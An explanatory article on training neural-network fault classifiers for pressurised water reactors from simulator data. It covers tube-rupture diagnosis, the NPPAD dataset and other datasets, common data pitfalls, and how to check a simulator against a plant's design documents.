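# Neural-Network Fault Diagnosis in Nuclear Power Plants: Validating Simulator Data and Trusting Plant Data

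## What a fault classifier does in a nuclear plant and why it learns from simulators

Neural-network fault diagnosis identifies what has gone wrong in a nuclear power plant from the pattern of its instrument readings. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which engineers set by running examples through it. Here the examples are recordings of plant faults, each labelled with the fault's name. Researchers have worked on the technique since about 1990, mostly to help control-room operators, who have to decide within minutes of a disturbance which emergency procedure to follow. Nearly all the recordings come from simulators rather than real faults, and most of the arguments about the technique concern this reliance on simulated data.

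### The plant and its instruments

Fault-diagnosis studies usually deal with the pressurised water reactor (PWR), the most common type of power reactor, which has two separate water circuits. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes these circuits for a plant with four cooling loops. In the reactor circuit, pumps drive water through the core, where fission heats it, and then through the loops, each with its own steam generator. One loop is also connected to the pressuriser, an electrically heated vessel containing water and steam. It holds the circuit at about 2,235 psi (154 bar) so that water hotter than 260 °C does not boil. A small stream of water continuously leaves the circuit for cleaning, and charging pumps return it at a controlled rate to keep the right amount of water in the circuit.

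Inside a steam generator, the reactor water flows through U-shaped tubes and the feedwater around them boils, at less than half the pressure. The steam drives a high-pressure turbine, passes through equipment that dries and reheats it, drives the low-pressure turbines and ends in the condenser, where cold water, separated from the steam by another set of tubes, turns it back into liquid. Pumps then return it to the steam generators through heaters and regulating valves. The reactor circuit lies entirely inside the containment, a building designed to hold in radioactive material, while most of the steam circuit lies outside it. The thin walls of the steam generator tubes therefore form part of the barrier between the reactor water and the outside world.

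Each of these parts has instruments, usually several for each quantity measured. A companion text, the NRC's *Westinghouse Four-Loop Design Transients*, lists four pressure and three level channels on the pressuriser, four neutron detectors outside the core to measure reactor power, and thermometers on the hot and cold sides of each loop. Each steam generator has three narrow-range level channels, and each steam line has three pressure channels. Flow meters are on the charging, steam and feedwater lines, and other instruments measure the turbine's inlet pressure and the generator's electrical output. Radiation monitors sample the containment, the air that ejectors draw from the condenser, and the water that operators bleed from the steam generators.

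Some of these readings need interpretation. For instance, a steam generator's level gauge measures the water in an outer channel, away from the tubes. A jump in steam flow temporarily raises the reading even though the vessel holds no more water than before, and a drop in steam flow lowers it.

### A tube rupture, reading by reading

Steam generator tube failures are the most frequent major accidents at operating PWRs, according to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Advanced Manual*. In these failures, a tube cracks or wears through, and reactor water flows into the steam side.

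The loss shows first in the pressuriser, where the water level falls, the steam above it expands, and the pressure drops. The control system raises the charging flow and switches on the heaters, which is enough to make up for a small leak but not a full rupture. In past events, the radiation monitor on the condenser's air ejector has sounded at almost the same time, because reactor water had already travelled there with the steam. The damaged steam generator gains water through the broken tube, so its level controller cuts the feedwater flow below the steam flow. The water level in the steam generator may therefore hardly change.

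In the manual's typical sequence, the reactor trips, or shuts down automatically, 232 seconds after the rupture. The signal for emergency water injection follows at 250 seconds, main feedwater shuts off at 257, and auxiliary feedwater starts at 310. The trip makes the level reading drop in every steam generator. The damaged generator can be identified because its reading then recovers sooner and rises faster.

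Events at the Ginna plant in New York State on 25 January 1982 followed this order fairly closely. A single tube burst at full power. In about a minute, the pressuriser's pressure fell from 2,197 to roughly 2,100 psi and its level fell from 47% to 30%, which implies a leak of about 750 gallons (2,800 litres) a minute. Alarms signalled a high level in the damaged steam generator, a mismatch between its steam and feedwater flows, and radiation at the air ejector. The reactor tripped about three minutes after the burst. The operators suspected the correct steam generator within minutes, but could firmly confirm this only about 15 minutes after the first alarms, when a portable radiation monitor gave a clear reading on its steam line. Automatic diagnosis is meant to shorten that delay.

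A tube rupture is hard to diagnose because another fault looks much the same at first. In a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), the reactor's cooling water escapes through a break or leak, and pressuriser level and pressure fall as they do in a tube rupture. A tube rupture is a special case of a LOCA in which the water ends up in a steam generator instead of the containment. According to the NRC, an ordinary LOCA leaves the pressures and levels of the steam generators largely unaffected and raises radiation in the containment, whereas a tube rupture raises the level in one steam generator and the radiation in the steam circuit. A broken steam line also lowers pressuriser level and pressure, because it cools the reactor water and makes it shrink, but steam pressure then falls as well.

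Small leaks are harder to diagnose. The mismatch between steam and feedwater flow can be too small to notice against the very large normal flows, and uneven auxiliary feedwater can hide the difference in level, so radiation may be the only definite sign left. A diagnostic network without radiation readings among its inputs would have little evidence of such a leak.

### From readings to a named fault

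Fault detection means deciding that the plant has left normal operation. Fault diagnosis means deciding which fault is present and, in some systems, where it is and how severe. At Ginna the fall in the pressuriser was enough for detection, but diagnosis had to wait for readings from the steam side. *Neural Networks and their Application to Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis* (Reifman, 1997), a survey of 34 publications, describes how the two usually work. For detection, a program compares measured values with expected ones and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. For diagnosis, it matches the relationships among the deviations, across the plant and over time, with the patterns of known faults.

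A neural classifier performs this matching as a single calculation. Its input is a window of readings, a table *x* with one row for each instrument and one column for each moment of measurement. Sixty instruments read once a second for two minutes give 7,200 numbers. From these the network computes, through successive layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, one score *z* for each condition on a fixed list of *K* conditions, normal operation among them. A last step turns the scores into probabilities:

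p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Each p_k lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step so that the correct condition gets a high probability on the labelled examples. The physics of pumps and pipes can enter the function solely through these examples.

As an example with invented figures, a reasonable output one minute into a moderate tube rupture might be 0.55 for the rupture, 0.40 for a small LOCA and 0.05 for everything else, and these would shift as the radiation and feedwater readings develop. A short window gives an early answer but may end before the readings that separate the two faults have moved. Reifman found some networks that used a few snapshots of each transient (the course of plant readings over time after a disturbance) and others that used its whole history but trained more slowly. Because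 the probabilities must add up to 1, the classifier gives a fault that is missing from its fixed list the name of one that is on it, and Reifman warned that it could do so with high confidence.

### Why real faults cannot supply the examples

A network needs many examples of tube ruptures and small LOCAs, with different break sizes and starting conditions, to learn to tell them apart. Operating plants have not produced that many. The tube ruptures that the NRC describes include those at Surry in 1976, Prairie Island in 1979, Ginna in 1982, North Anna in 1987 and McGuire in 1989. These five occurred over thirteen years, even though tube rupture is the most frequent major accident. According to the manual, every tube failure is also unique. The leak at Surry, for example, was 330 gallons a minute, less than half the size of Ginna's.

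Engineers cannot make up the shortage by experiment, because safety requirements make it impractical to stage accidents in a commercial plant (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2022, *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants*). Plant owners also seldom publish their operating records. Even simulated fault data was mostly private, which made it difficult to compare algorithms, until Qi and colleagues released theirs as an open dataset, NPPAD.

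Research reactors are easier to access but provide little more data. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) used recordings of 24 rapid shutdowns, each about 800 seconds long. Twenty were used for training and four for validation, and the researchers expected the small number of recordings to limit performance. Rapid shutdowns are also far more common than burst tubes.

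The shortage affects detection less than diagnosis, because a plant in normal operation generates data every day. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) presents a detector that needs no labelled faults and was validated on real data from PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University. The earlier fault-diagnosis and accident-classification networks that the paper reviews used data from RELAP5, a safety-analysis program, or from a PWR simulator. Identifying a fault requires labelled examples of that fault, and for most faults only a simulator can provide them in quantity.

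### Simulators and the documents behind them

The programs that provide the data differ mainly in how closely they follow a particular plant. A basic-principle simulator is a simplified desktop program for teaching how a type of plant behaves. Examples include the generic PWR version of PCTRAN, which runs on a personal computer, and a suite that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distributes for education. A full-scope simulator replicates one plant's control room and drives it with a detailed model of that plant's systems. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators* (2021) reports that almost every plant site now has at least one, for training and examining operators. A system code, such as RELAP5, is a detailed thermal-hydraulic program for safety analysis. It calculates how water, steam and heat move through the plant, and has no control room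 attached. Engineers have long used such codes to work out how accidents progress, and *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes how networks now learn to forecast accident readings to get around the codes' limits.

Each of these programs represents a real plant only as far as its builders have used that plant's design documents. The safety analysis report, or for some designs the design control document, describes the plant's systems and gives its calculated response to a list of accidents. For the rupture of two tubes in one steam generator, for example, EDF Energy's accident analysis covers the causes, safety criteria, methods and assumptions, followed by a short-term and a long-term study. Heat balances give the flows, temperatures and pressures around the steam circuit at a stated power. Setpoint lists give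 the value at which each alarm or protective action occurs, and logic diagrams show which combination of signals starts each action.

These documents define the plant as designed, and their accident calculations often use conservative (deliberately unfavourable) assumptions. US analyses of a LOCA, for instance, start from 102% reactor power to allow for instrument error. Such calculations show that the plant stays within its safety limits, but they do not aim to predict the most likely course of the readings, which a classifier needs to learn.

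### The first networks

Neural-network fault diagnosis in nuclear plants used simulator data from the beginning. Bartlett and Uhrig (1992), in *Nuclear Power Plant Status Diagnostics Using an Artificial Neural Network*, trained a network on scenarios from a plant training simulator. The scenarios covered normal operation and seven accidents: loss of coolant from the hot or the cold side of the circuit, ejection of a control rod, total loss of off-site power, a break in the main steam line or the main feedwater line, and a steam generator tube leak. They reported good results and called for more research, and Bartlett's later work included a fault adviser for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. *Fault diagnosis in nuclear power plants using an artificial neural network technique*, a conference paper from another group in the same period, covers both sensor and process faults. Its technique was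 intended for LYDIA, a real-time support system for control-room operators.

The field grew quickly. According to Reifman, early reviews in 1991 covered only three applications in plant diagnosis, while his own survey six years later covered dozens. Most of the studies he reviewed tested their networks on data with artificial noise added, which suggests that the original signals were cleaner than a plant's. He complained that training takes large amounts of data, whose quality "strongly affects the success of the approach". This is still true, because the source of the data has hardly changed. The more recent studies that Qi and colleagues list took five accidents from a version of RELAP5, seven from an online PWR simulator and ten from a commercial simulator called 3KEYMASTER.

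### What a reliable diagnosis depends on

The training data must resemble the plant. NRC staff recorded their teaching examples on the Trojan plant's training simulator, and they advise caution in applying the curves to any operating plant because even minor differences in setpoints, capacities or layout could change the readings significantly. In a tube rupture, for example, Trojan's setpoints trip the reactor at 1,865 psi and start emergency injection at 1,807 psi, a gap of 58 psi. At Ginna the two signals came at about 1,900 and 1,720 psi, a gap about three times as large, so the sequence there would not match the timing a network had learned from Trojan. The simulator's model can also be wrong. Simulated tube ruptures sometimes show the pressuriser refilling towards overflow, which the NRC attributes in some cases to limitations of the pressuriser model. Differences between simulator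 and plant have also been a problem in training people. The IAEA lists operator training on a simulator that differed from the real control room among the factors that contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

The readings fed to the network must also be accurate. Analysis of the Ginna event showed that an instrument measuring reactor pressure read about 50 psi too low, perhaps throughout the event. After the trip, the narrow-range level gauges on the steam generators fell from about 47% to 10% while the wide-range gauge rose slightly. The investigators attributed this contradiction partly to the wide-range gauge's calibration for cold water. An experienced operator who knows the gauge can disregard it, but a classifier uses every reading it receives. If every reading in its training data was exact, it has had no examples of wrong ones to learn from.

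## Producing labelled fault data with a plant simulator

Researchers produce training examples in six steps. They choose a simulator, list the faults, set the severities and the plant's starting state, insert a fault into the running simulation, record the readings, and label the recording with the fault's name. Each choice also determines what the training data leaves out. Qi and colleagues documented all six steps for NPPAD, their 2022 open dataset, so it is the main example here.

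### Choosing the simulator

Qi and colleagues used PCTRAN, a basic-principle simulator from the American company Micro-Simulation Technology that dates from 1985. Their version models a three-loop PWR, while the IAEA distributes a two-loop version that represents a generic plant with a heat output of 1,800 MW. According to the IAEA's *PCTRAN Generic Pressurized Water Reactor Simulator Exercise Handbook* (2019), the simplified designs in basic-principle simulators let professionals grasp the fundamentals without the detail of a full-scope simulator. The handbook describes the general behaviour of the simulated plant as accurate, but says the simulator is "not intended to be used for any safety analysis purposes".

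*Entropy-Driven Intelligent Diagnosis for SMR Loss of Coolant Accidents* gives PCTRAN a wider role, describing it as mainly a tool for safety analysis and operator training, and Qi and colleagues mention plant-specific versions for risk assessment and emergency exercises. These descriptions are compatible with the IAEA's restriction, which applies only to the generic model that the agency distributes. Still, training a classifier requires more accuracy than showing a student that pressure falls after a pipe breaks, because the classifier learns how far and how fast it falls and in what order the other readings follow. Whether PCTRAN is accurate enough for that depends on how closely its results match measured events.

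### The equations inside PCTRAN

PCTRAN calculates its main readings from linked models of the core, the coolant and the steam generators. For the core it uses the point-kinetics equations:

dn/dt = [(ρ − β) / l] · n + λC

dC/dt = (β / l) · n − λC

Here n is the density of neutrons, which is proportional to fission power, and l is the neutron lifetime. The reactivity ρ measures how far the chain reaction is from balance. It is zero at steady power and becomes negative when control rods go in. Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission, but a small fraction β appears later, when certain fission products decay. C is the concentration of those products and λ is their decay rate. After a rod insertion, n drops steeply at first and then more slowly, because the products already present keep releasing neutrons.

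These equations treat the core as a single point, so power rises and falls by the same proportion everywhere. In a real core, a rod that drops on one side lowers the power mostly around itself, so the neutron detectors outside the core give different readings. The IAEA's list of PCTRAN variables has only one reading for neutron flux, so a network cannot learn these differences from it. The published equations also lump all delayed neutrons into one group with one decay rate, while the standard treatment uses six groups.

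For the coolant, PCTRAN divides the reactor circuit into two regions. The pressuriser holds boiling water and steam with a total mass M₂, and the rest of the circuit holds liquid water below its boiling point, with mass M₁:

dM₁/dt = W_EC − W₁₂ − W_LR

dM₂/dt = W₁₂ − W₂₂

W_EC is the flow of emergency water into the circuit, W_LR the flow out through a break, W₁₂ the flow from the liquid region into the pressuriser, and W₂₂ the discharge from the pressuriser. Each region also has an energy balance:

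dU/dt = W₁₂h₁₂ − W₂₂h₂₂

M₁ · dh_s/dt = W_EC(h_EC − h_s) − W_LR(h_LR − h_s) − W₁₂(h₁₂ − h_s) + V₁ · dP/dt + Q_C − Q_SG

U is the internal energy of the pressuriser's contents, and each h is the enthalpy, or heat content per kilogram, of the stream with the same subscript. The liquid region has enthalpy h_s and volume V₁. P is the pressure, Q_C the heat from the core and Q_SG the heat that passes to the steam generators. (Qi and colleagues print W₁₂ in both terms of the first equation, but the mass balance shows that the outgoing flow must be W₂₂.)

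The pressure follows from the condition that the pressuriser's contents fill its fixed volume V₂:

V₂ = M₂ · [x · v_g + (1 − x) · v_f]

where x is the share of the mass that is steam, and v_g and v_f are the volumes of a kilogram of steam and of water. When a pipe breaks, W_LR drains the liquid region and water flows back out of the pressuriser, which makes W₁₂ negative. Less mass then has to fill the same space, so the pressure drops.

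This model tracks mass and energy but has no equation for momentum, so it cannot calculate how steam and water move past each other in a pipe. It also keeps the steam and water in the pressuriser at the same temperature and gives all the liquid elsewhere a single enthalpy. In the published equations, the position of a break affects the results only through h_LR, the enthalpy of the escaping water. The program must contain more detail, because it reports separate hot-side and cold-side temperatures for each loop. Even so, the difference between a hot-leg and a cold-leg break in PCTRAN data comes from a greatly simplified model of the flow.

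Heat passes to the steam side according to

Q = u_w · A_w · (T_avg − T_SG)

where u_w is a heat transfer coefficient, A_w the area of tube under water, T_avg the average temperature of the reactor water and T_SG the boiling temperature on the steam side. If the steam generator dries out, A_w shrinks and the reactor water heats up. The equation leaves out the cooling of the water along the tubes and any difference between one tube and another.

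A load rejection, in which the turbine suddenly sheds some or all of its electrical load, shows how the models work together. In the run that Qi and colleagues describe, turbine power falls first. The steam generators then take less heat from the reactor water, so its average temperature rises. The warmer water makes ρ negative, and core power falls too. The steam generator's level rises for a while, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the lower steam flow. This fits a balance of water coming in and steam going out, but on a real gauge, a drop in steam flow first lowers the reading because the steam bubbles in the water shrink. A network trained on such a run could learn the wrong initial direction for one of its main steam-side readings.

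The turbine hall gets even less detail. The IAEA's list of variables includes turbine load, steam and feedwater flows, and radiation in the condenser off-gas, but not condenser vacuum or feedwater heater temperatures. A network that has to recognise a leaking heater or a loss of vacuum needs data from another simulator.

### Listing the faults and setting their severity

NPPAD covers normal operation and 17 faults. Nine start in the reactor circuit: a LOCA on the hot or the cold side, a tube rupture in steam generator A or B, a seized coolant pump, withdrawal or insertion of control rods, dilution of the neutron-absorbing boron in the water, and a break in the letdown line, which carries water out for cleaning. Five start on the steam side: a steam line break inside or outside the containment, a feedwater line break, a turbine trip and a load rejection. The other three are a loss of AC power,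 a disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically, and a spark that can ignite hydrogen in the containment.

This selection closely follows the simulator's menu. The IAEA's version offers 20 numbered malfunctions, one of them an empty slot. NPPAD leaves out four that concern damaged fuel or the containment, splits rod movement into two conditions, and has a feedwater line break in place of the empty slot. The menu was made for teaching, so it does not reflect how often faults occur, and some items make little sense on their own. The spark, for example, would have nothing to ignite in a healthy plant, and the IAEA's exercises include it as an optional step after a large LOCA has uncovered the core and released hydrogen.

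Twelve of the 17 faults have a severity setting. For pipe breaks in the reactor, steam and feedwater circuits, it is a percentage of 100 cm², so 100% means a round hole about 11 cm across. For a tube rupture, it is a percentage of one fully broken tube, and for a load rejection, it is the percentage of full load that the turbine sheds. A turbine trip has no severity setting. Since every run starts from the same state, repeating a turbine trip would produce the same curves, and a network could not learn from them how turbine trips vary.

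Other researchers have chosen very different fault severities. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* (Stefenon and Yow, 2026) also used PCTRAN, but set the malfunction parameters to 1,000% of normal and recorded up to ten minutes after each fault began. Faults of that size are the easiest to recognise, and operators need the least help with them. *Accurate Classification of Minor Leaks in Primary Loop Systems* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated leaks only 0.67, 0.067 and 0.0067 cm in diameter in a CPR1000, a Chinese three-loop PWR. Even the largest is narrower than the 1 cm² break in NPPAD's first numbered LOCA file, which is about 1.1 cm across.

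Leaks this small need much longer recordings, because the charging flow can replace the lost water. Yang and colleagues therefore recorded six days of leakage at one reading per second, after two hours of normal operation. NPPAD's runs each last little more than an hour, so they would end long before such a leak became noticeable.

### Setting the starting state

All NPPAD runs start at 100% power, although PCTRAN does not require this. The IAEA's version comes with 12 stored starting states, including 100% and 75% power at the beginning, middle and end of the fuel cycle. The starting state affects nearly every reading. At half power, steam and feedwater flows are roughly half as large, so a network trained only at full power may mistake normal half-power flows for a fault. Stefenon and Yow cite work by Lin and colleagues in which networks trained at a single power level generalised poorly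 to others.

Some datasets vary the starting state. Mena, Borrelli and Kerby (2022), in *Expanded analysis of machine learning models for nuclear transient identification using TPOT*, used the GPWR simulator to simulate 12 events from 15 starting conditions, producing more than 100,000 data points. They trained conventional machine-learning models rather than neural networks, but the data would suit either. The drawback is that each additional starting state requires simulating every fault at every severity again.

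### Inserting, recording and labelling

A PCTRAN user normally starts each accident by hand, clicking through a series of steps. Qi and colleagues wrote a script to automate this. It opened the program, brought the plant to full power, selected the accident, its severity and the length of the run, and saved the output. The fault always began 20 seconds into the run. The script recorded the plant every 10 seconds for about 4,000 seconds on average, which gives roughly 400 readings of each variable per run.

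The script took over 1,350 hours, or about eight weeks of continuous computing, to produce 1,217 runs on one ordinary desktop computer. At 4,000 seconds each, the runs add up to about 1,352 hours of plant time, so the simulator seems to have run at about the speed of a real plant. Using more computers would shorten the wait.

Labelling took almost no effort because the script specified the fault to insert in each run. Each condition has its own folder, and for the graded faults the file number gives the severity. Every run comes with a table of plant readings, a table of radiation data and a text report of what the plant's subsystems did. The dataset takes up about 15 GB.

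The reading interval limits what a network can learn about timing. In the NRC's typical tube rupture, the signal for emergency injection and the shut-off of main feedwater are seven seconds apart. With a reading every 10 seconds, both changes can appear in the same row of the table. The order of such events can help tell similar faults apart, especially on the steam side, where valves close within seconds of a trip.

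The choice of variables needs equal care, because a simulator can record quantities that no plant measures. The IAEA's list for PCTRAN includes the flow through a broken steam generator tube, the flow out of a break in the reactor circuit, and the peak temperature of the fuel. A network given the tube leak flow can detect the leak just from whether that flow is above zero, and it will fail in a plant that has no such meter. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) uses 96 NPPAD variables and describes them as standard measurements available in any PWR. The variable names it quotes match the IAEA's codes, so NPPAD may include such quantities, and users should check its columns for them before training.

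Recording too few variables also causes problems. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, recorded 26 variables from a CPR1000 simulator, covering temperatures, pressures, levels, power, and coolant and steam flows. They did not include radiation readings, containment pressure or feedwater flow, which are among the best evidence for distinguishing a tube rupture from an ordinary LOCA. Their simpler networks most often mistook tube ruptures for LOCAs. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two accidents, but the choice of inputs probably made it worse.

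### Full-scope simulators and system codes

A full-scope simulator covers the steam and turbine systems that PCTRAN simplifies. In *Research on fault diagnosis of nuclear power one-two circuit*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) used one for the AP1000, a Westinghouse PWR design. They inserted 16 faults in the reactor coolant, main steam, condensate and main feedwater systems, at 10%, 50% and 100% power. They saved 10,725 parameters from the simulated control system every second for 20 minutes, and turned each second's values into a 104 by 104 pixel greyscale image.

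This gave 57,600 pictures, but far fewer independent examples, because neighbouring pictures are one second apart and nearly identical. The total equals sixteen faults at three power levels with 1,200 pictures each, so the dataset apparently consists of 48 runs, with a single severity for each fault. NPPAD has 25 times as many runs. Chen and colleagues also warn that redundant parameters may affect the diagnosis, since a network given more than 10,000 signals can pick up on incidental ones.

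System codes model the physics in more detail than full-scope simulators. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder*, compared the two for simulating LOCAs in the HPR1000, a newer Chinese PWR. They chose the code ARSAC because water and steam flow together in a LOCA and the heat transfer at the pipe walls needs more detailed modelling. ARSAC solves separate mass, momentum and energy equations for water and steam, six in all, so the two can have different speeds and temperatures. The dataset contains 356 runs, with breaks 0.1 to 35.1 cm across on the hot or cold side.

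The extra physics came with a narrow range of faults, since every run is a LOCA. The recordings also stop after 100 seconds, before a 0.1 cm break has had much time to affect the plant. The 38 recorded parameters are values calculated at points in the model, so they leave out instrument behaviour.

Detailed codes can also produce very large files. Stakhanova and Dressner (2025) present a collection of 1,102 severe-accident simulations from the code ASTEC that takes up about 77 terabytes. That is about 70 GB per simulation, more than four times the size of all of NPPAD. Converting the files to a more compact format reduces their size by about 96%.

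| Dataset | Simulator and plant | Faults | Starting power | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | PCTRAN, three-loop PWR | 17, of which 12 graded | 100% | every 10 s for about 4,000 s |
| Chen and colleagues | full-scope, AP1000 | 16 | 10%, 50%, 100% | every second for 20 minutes |
| Fang and colleagues | 3KEYMASTER, CPR1000 | 3, in 20 sizes each | 100% | every second for 15 minutes |
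| Li, Qiu and colleagues | ARSAC, HPR1000 | LOCAs at 2 positions | design values | twice a second for 100 s |
| Yang and colleagues | CPR1000 simulator | leaks at 3 positions, in 3 sizes | normal operation | every second for 6 days |

### Clean signals and a fixed starting time

Simulated readings normally contain no measurement noise. If the steam flow is perfectly steady in every normal example, a network can learn to classify the slightest change as a fault, although readings from real flow meters fluctuate constantly. Fang and colleagues therefore added 5% random noise to their data, while Yang and colleagues added 0.5%. The tenfold difference between these two CPR1000 studies suggests that neither figure came from plant measurements.

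A network can also learn to use the time of insertion to detect a fault. In NPPAD every fault begins at 20 seconds, and in Fang and colleagues' data at 40 seconds. A network that receives the time as an input, or always receives a window starting at the same point, can learn to expect a fault at that time. In a real plant, nobody knows in advance when a fault will start. Inserting each fault at a random time and cutting the windows at random positions would prevent the network from relying on the timing.

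Labels near the fault insertion also need checking, because the first readings of a run show a healthy plant but sit in a folder named after the fault. For NPPAD, the number of such readings is unclear. Ohemeng and Sheldon report that the accident files begin when the fault does, which contradicts the 20 seconds of normal operation that Qi and colleagues describe. Anyone using the data has to look at the curves before deciding which rows to label as normal.

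### Combined failures and operator actions

NPPAD contains no runs in which a safety system fails after an accident has begun. Qi and colleagues explain that there are too many such cases to cover, and a rough calculation supports this. Seventeen faults can form 136 pairs, and simulating ten severities of each fault in a pair would take 13,600 runs, or about 15,000 hours at NPPAD's average run length. Varying the delay between the two faults would multiply the total again.

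A few researchers have simulated some of these conditions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Composite Fault Diagnosis Model for NPPs Based on Bayesian-EfficientNet Module*, simulated six single faults in an AP1000 at 50%, 75% and 100% power, and three combinations of faults at full power only. Two of the combinations pair a cold-side LOCA with a break on the steam side, one in a steam pipe and the other in a feedwater pipe. Such pairs are hard to diagnose because both breaks lower the pressure in the reactor circuit. They are also hard to label. The researchers gave each combination its own class, so a network trained this way has no label for a pair they did not simulate.

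Operator actions are missing for a similar reason. NPPAD's script sets the accident, its severity and the length of the run, and the simulated plant then runs for over an hour without intervention. A real crew would begin to intervene within minutes, for example by isolating a damaged steam generator, which would change the later readings in each run. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* describes a dataset that does include interventions, combining several component failures with emergency measures by the operators. However, all its runs simulate the same Korean plant design and start with the loss of the system that cools pumps and other components.

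### The shortage of normal data

A simulator can produce as much normal-operation data as needed, but fault datasets usually contain very little. NPPAD has a single normal file, in which Ohemeng and Sheldon count 302 readings, or about 50 minutes. Fang and colleagues had 3,300 normal samples and 51,600 fault samples. One normal run of 900 seconds and the first 40 seconds of each of the 60 fault runs would add up to 3,300. If that is how they obtained their normal data, most of it is the same 40 seconds repeated 60 times, apart from the added noise.

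Ohemeng and Sheldon found that NPPAD's normal record is not steady. About half of the variables had different distributions in the first 200 readings and the last 102. A detector that they set for 1% false alarms on the early part raised false alarms on more than 30% of the later part. This drift may also explain why their detector flagged every reading from the spark runs as abnormal, although a spark with no hydrogen to burn should leave the plant unchanged. The detector may have picked up a difference between the recordings that was unrelated to the spark.

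Having too little normal data especially affects the diagnosis of turbine-side faults, where the control system often brings the plant close to its earlier state. Load rejections, rod insertions and turbine trips were the only faults in NPPAD with readings that Ohemeng and Sheldon's detector classified as normal. A network needs examples of both load rejections and ordinary power reductions to tell them apart. PCTRAN can simulate ordinary reductions, since the IAEA's exercises include planned changes between 100% and 75% power, but NPPAD's one normal run stays at full power. Yang and colleagues trained on 24 hours of normal operation that included routine load changes, which is closer to the data a diagnostic system would receive on most days.

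## Checking the simulator against the plant's design documents

Researchers without a plant's operating records can often still obtain its design documents and use them to check whether the simulator represents the plant as designed. They should check steady operation first, then the settings of the protection system, and finally whole transients. This order helps because an error in steady operation, such as a wrong steam flow at full power, would distort every transient that starts from that state.

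### Choosing the plant and the revision

The comparison needs one reference plant. NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022), a draft guide, defines this as the specific plant from which a simulator takes its control-room layout, control arrangement and design data. The IAEA's generic version of PCTRAN has no such plant, so no safety analysis report describes it exactly. The IAEA's handbook lists the simulator's setpoints, but checking against those would only compare the program with its own manual.

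The AP1000 is easier to check because its design documents are public. The accident chapter of the *AP1000 Design Control Document* gives the assumptions, event times and curves for each accident it analyses. Westinghouse has revised the document many times, and an event table from one revision may not match the setpoints in another, so a researcher should take every number from the same revision and record which one.

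### Comparing steady operation

The researcher runs the simulator without a fault until its readings settle, then compares each reading with the design value. A Chinese standard for training simulators, the National Energy Administration's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2021), lists readings to compare, including steam generator level, charging and letdown flow, steam flow and temperature, turbine inlet pressure and generator output.

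The comparison has to cover several power levels, because agreement at full power may only mean that the developers adjusted the model to match there. Chen and colleagues' AP1000 dataset, for instance, contains faults starting from 10%, 50% and 100% power, so all three starting states need checking.

On the steam side, the main check is the heat balance:

Q = W · (h_s − h_fw)

Q is the heat that the steam generators pass to the steam circuit, and W is the steam flow, which in steady operation nearly equals the feedwater flow. h_s is the enthalpy of the steam leaving the steam generators, and h_fw is the enthalpy of the feedwater entering them.

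At full power, the AP1000's nominal steam flow is about 1,887 kg/s from its two steam generators together. The steam leaves at about 57.6 bar with 0.25% moisture, and the feedwater arrives at about 227 °C. Steam tables give enthalpies of roughly 2,783 kJ/kg for the steam and 975 kJ/kg for the feedwater, so

Q ≈ 1,887 × (2,783 − 975) ≈ 3,412,000 kW = 3,412 MW

The calculated value agrees to about 0.1% with the design value of 3,415 MW, of which the core supplies 3,400 MW and the coolant pumps most of the rest. An AP1000 simulator's recorded flow, pressure and temperatures should give nearly the same result when put into the equation. A result near half the design value would suggest that the recorded flow belongs to only one steam generator.

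A correct total can hide errors that cancel out. If the simulated steam flow were 2% too high and the feedwater 8 °C too hot, Q would be almost unchanged. The network would receive both wrong readings as inputs, so each reading also needs its own comparison.

The heat balance can also test faults in the turbine hall, which the accident chapter mostly leaves out. Revision 16 of the *AP1000 Design Control Document* does cover the loss of a feedwater heater. The analysts took a train of low-pressure heaters out of service, calculated the state of the water at the feedwater pump inlet, and then recalculated the heat balance through the high-pressure heaters to find the new temperature at the steam generators. The worst single failure lowers the feedwater temperature by less than 79.5 °F (44 °C) and raises the heat load on the reactor by less than 10% of full power.

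A researcher can insert the same fault into the simulator, wait for a new steady state and compare the results with both limits. For a full 44 °C drop with the steam flow unchanged, the equation above gives an increase of about 11%. That is slightly over the published limit, so either the calculated drop is smaller than 44 °C or the steam flow changes as well. A simulator that only lowers the feedwater temperature, without recalculating the flows around the turbine, would not reproduce any such change.

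### Comparing setpoints, delays and logic

Setpoints are best tested one at a time, by slowly changing a single quantity, such as pressuriser pressure, and noting the value at which the simulated protection system acts. This separates errors in the settings from errors in the physics, either of which could delay a reactor trip in a full transient.

The delay between a signal and its action also needs checking. Event tables in Revision 18 of the *AP1000 Design Control Document* imply the following delays:

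| Signal | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| High pressuriser pressure | control rods begin to drop | 2.0 s |
| Low reactor coolant pump speed | control rods begin to drop | 0.77 s |
| Low steam generator level (narrow range) | control rods begin to drop | 2.0 s |
| Low steam line pressure | steam and feedwater isolation valves closed | 12 s |
| Low steam line pressure | valves of the emergency water tanks fully open | 17 s |
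| Low steam generator level (wide range) | passive cooler starts | 17 s |

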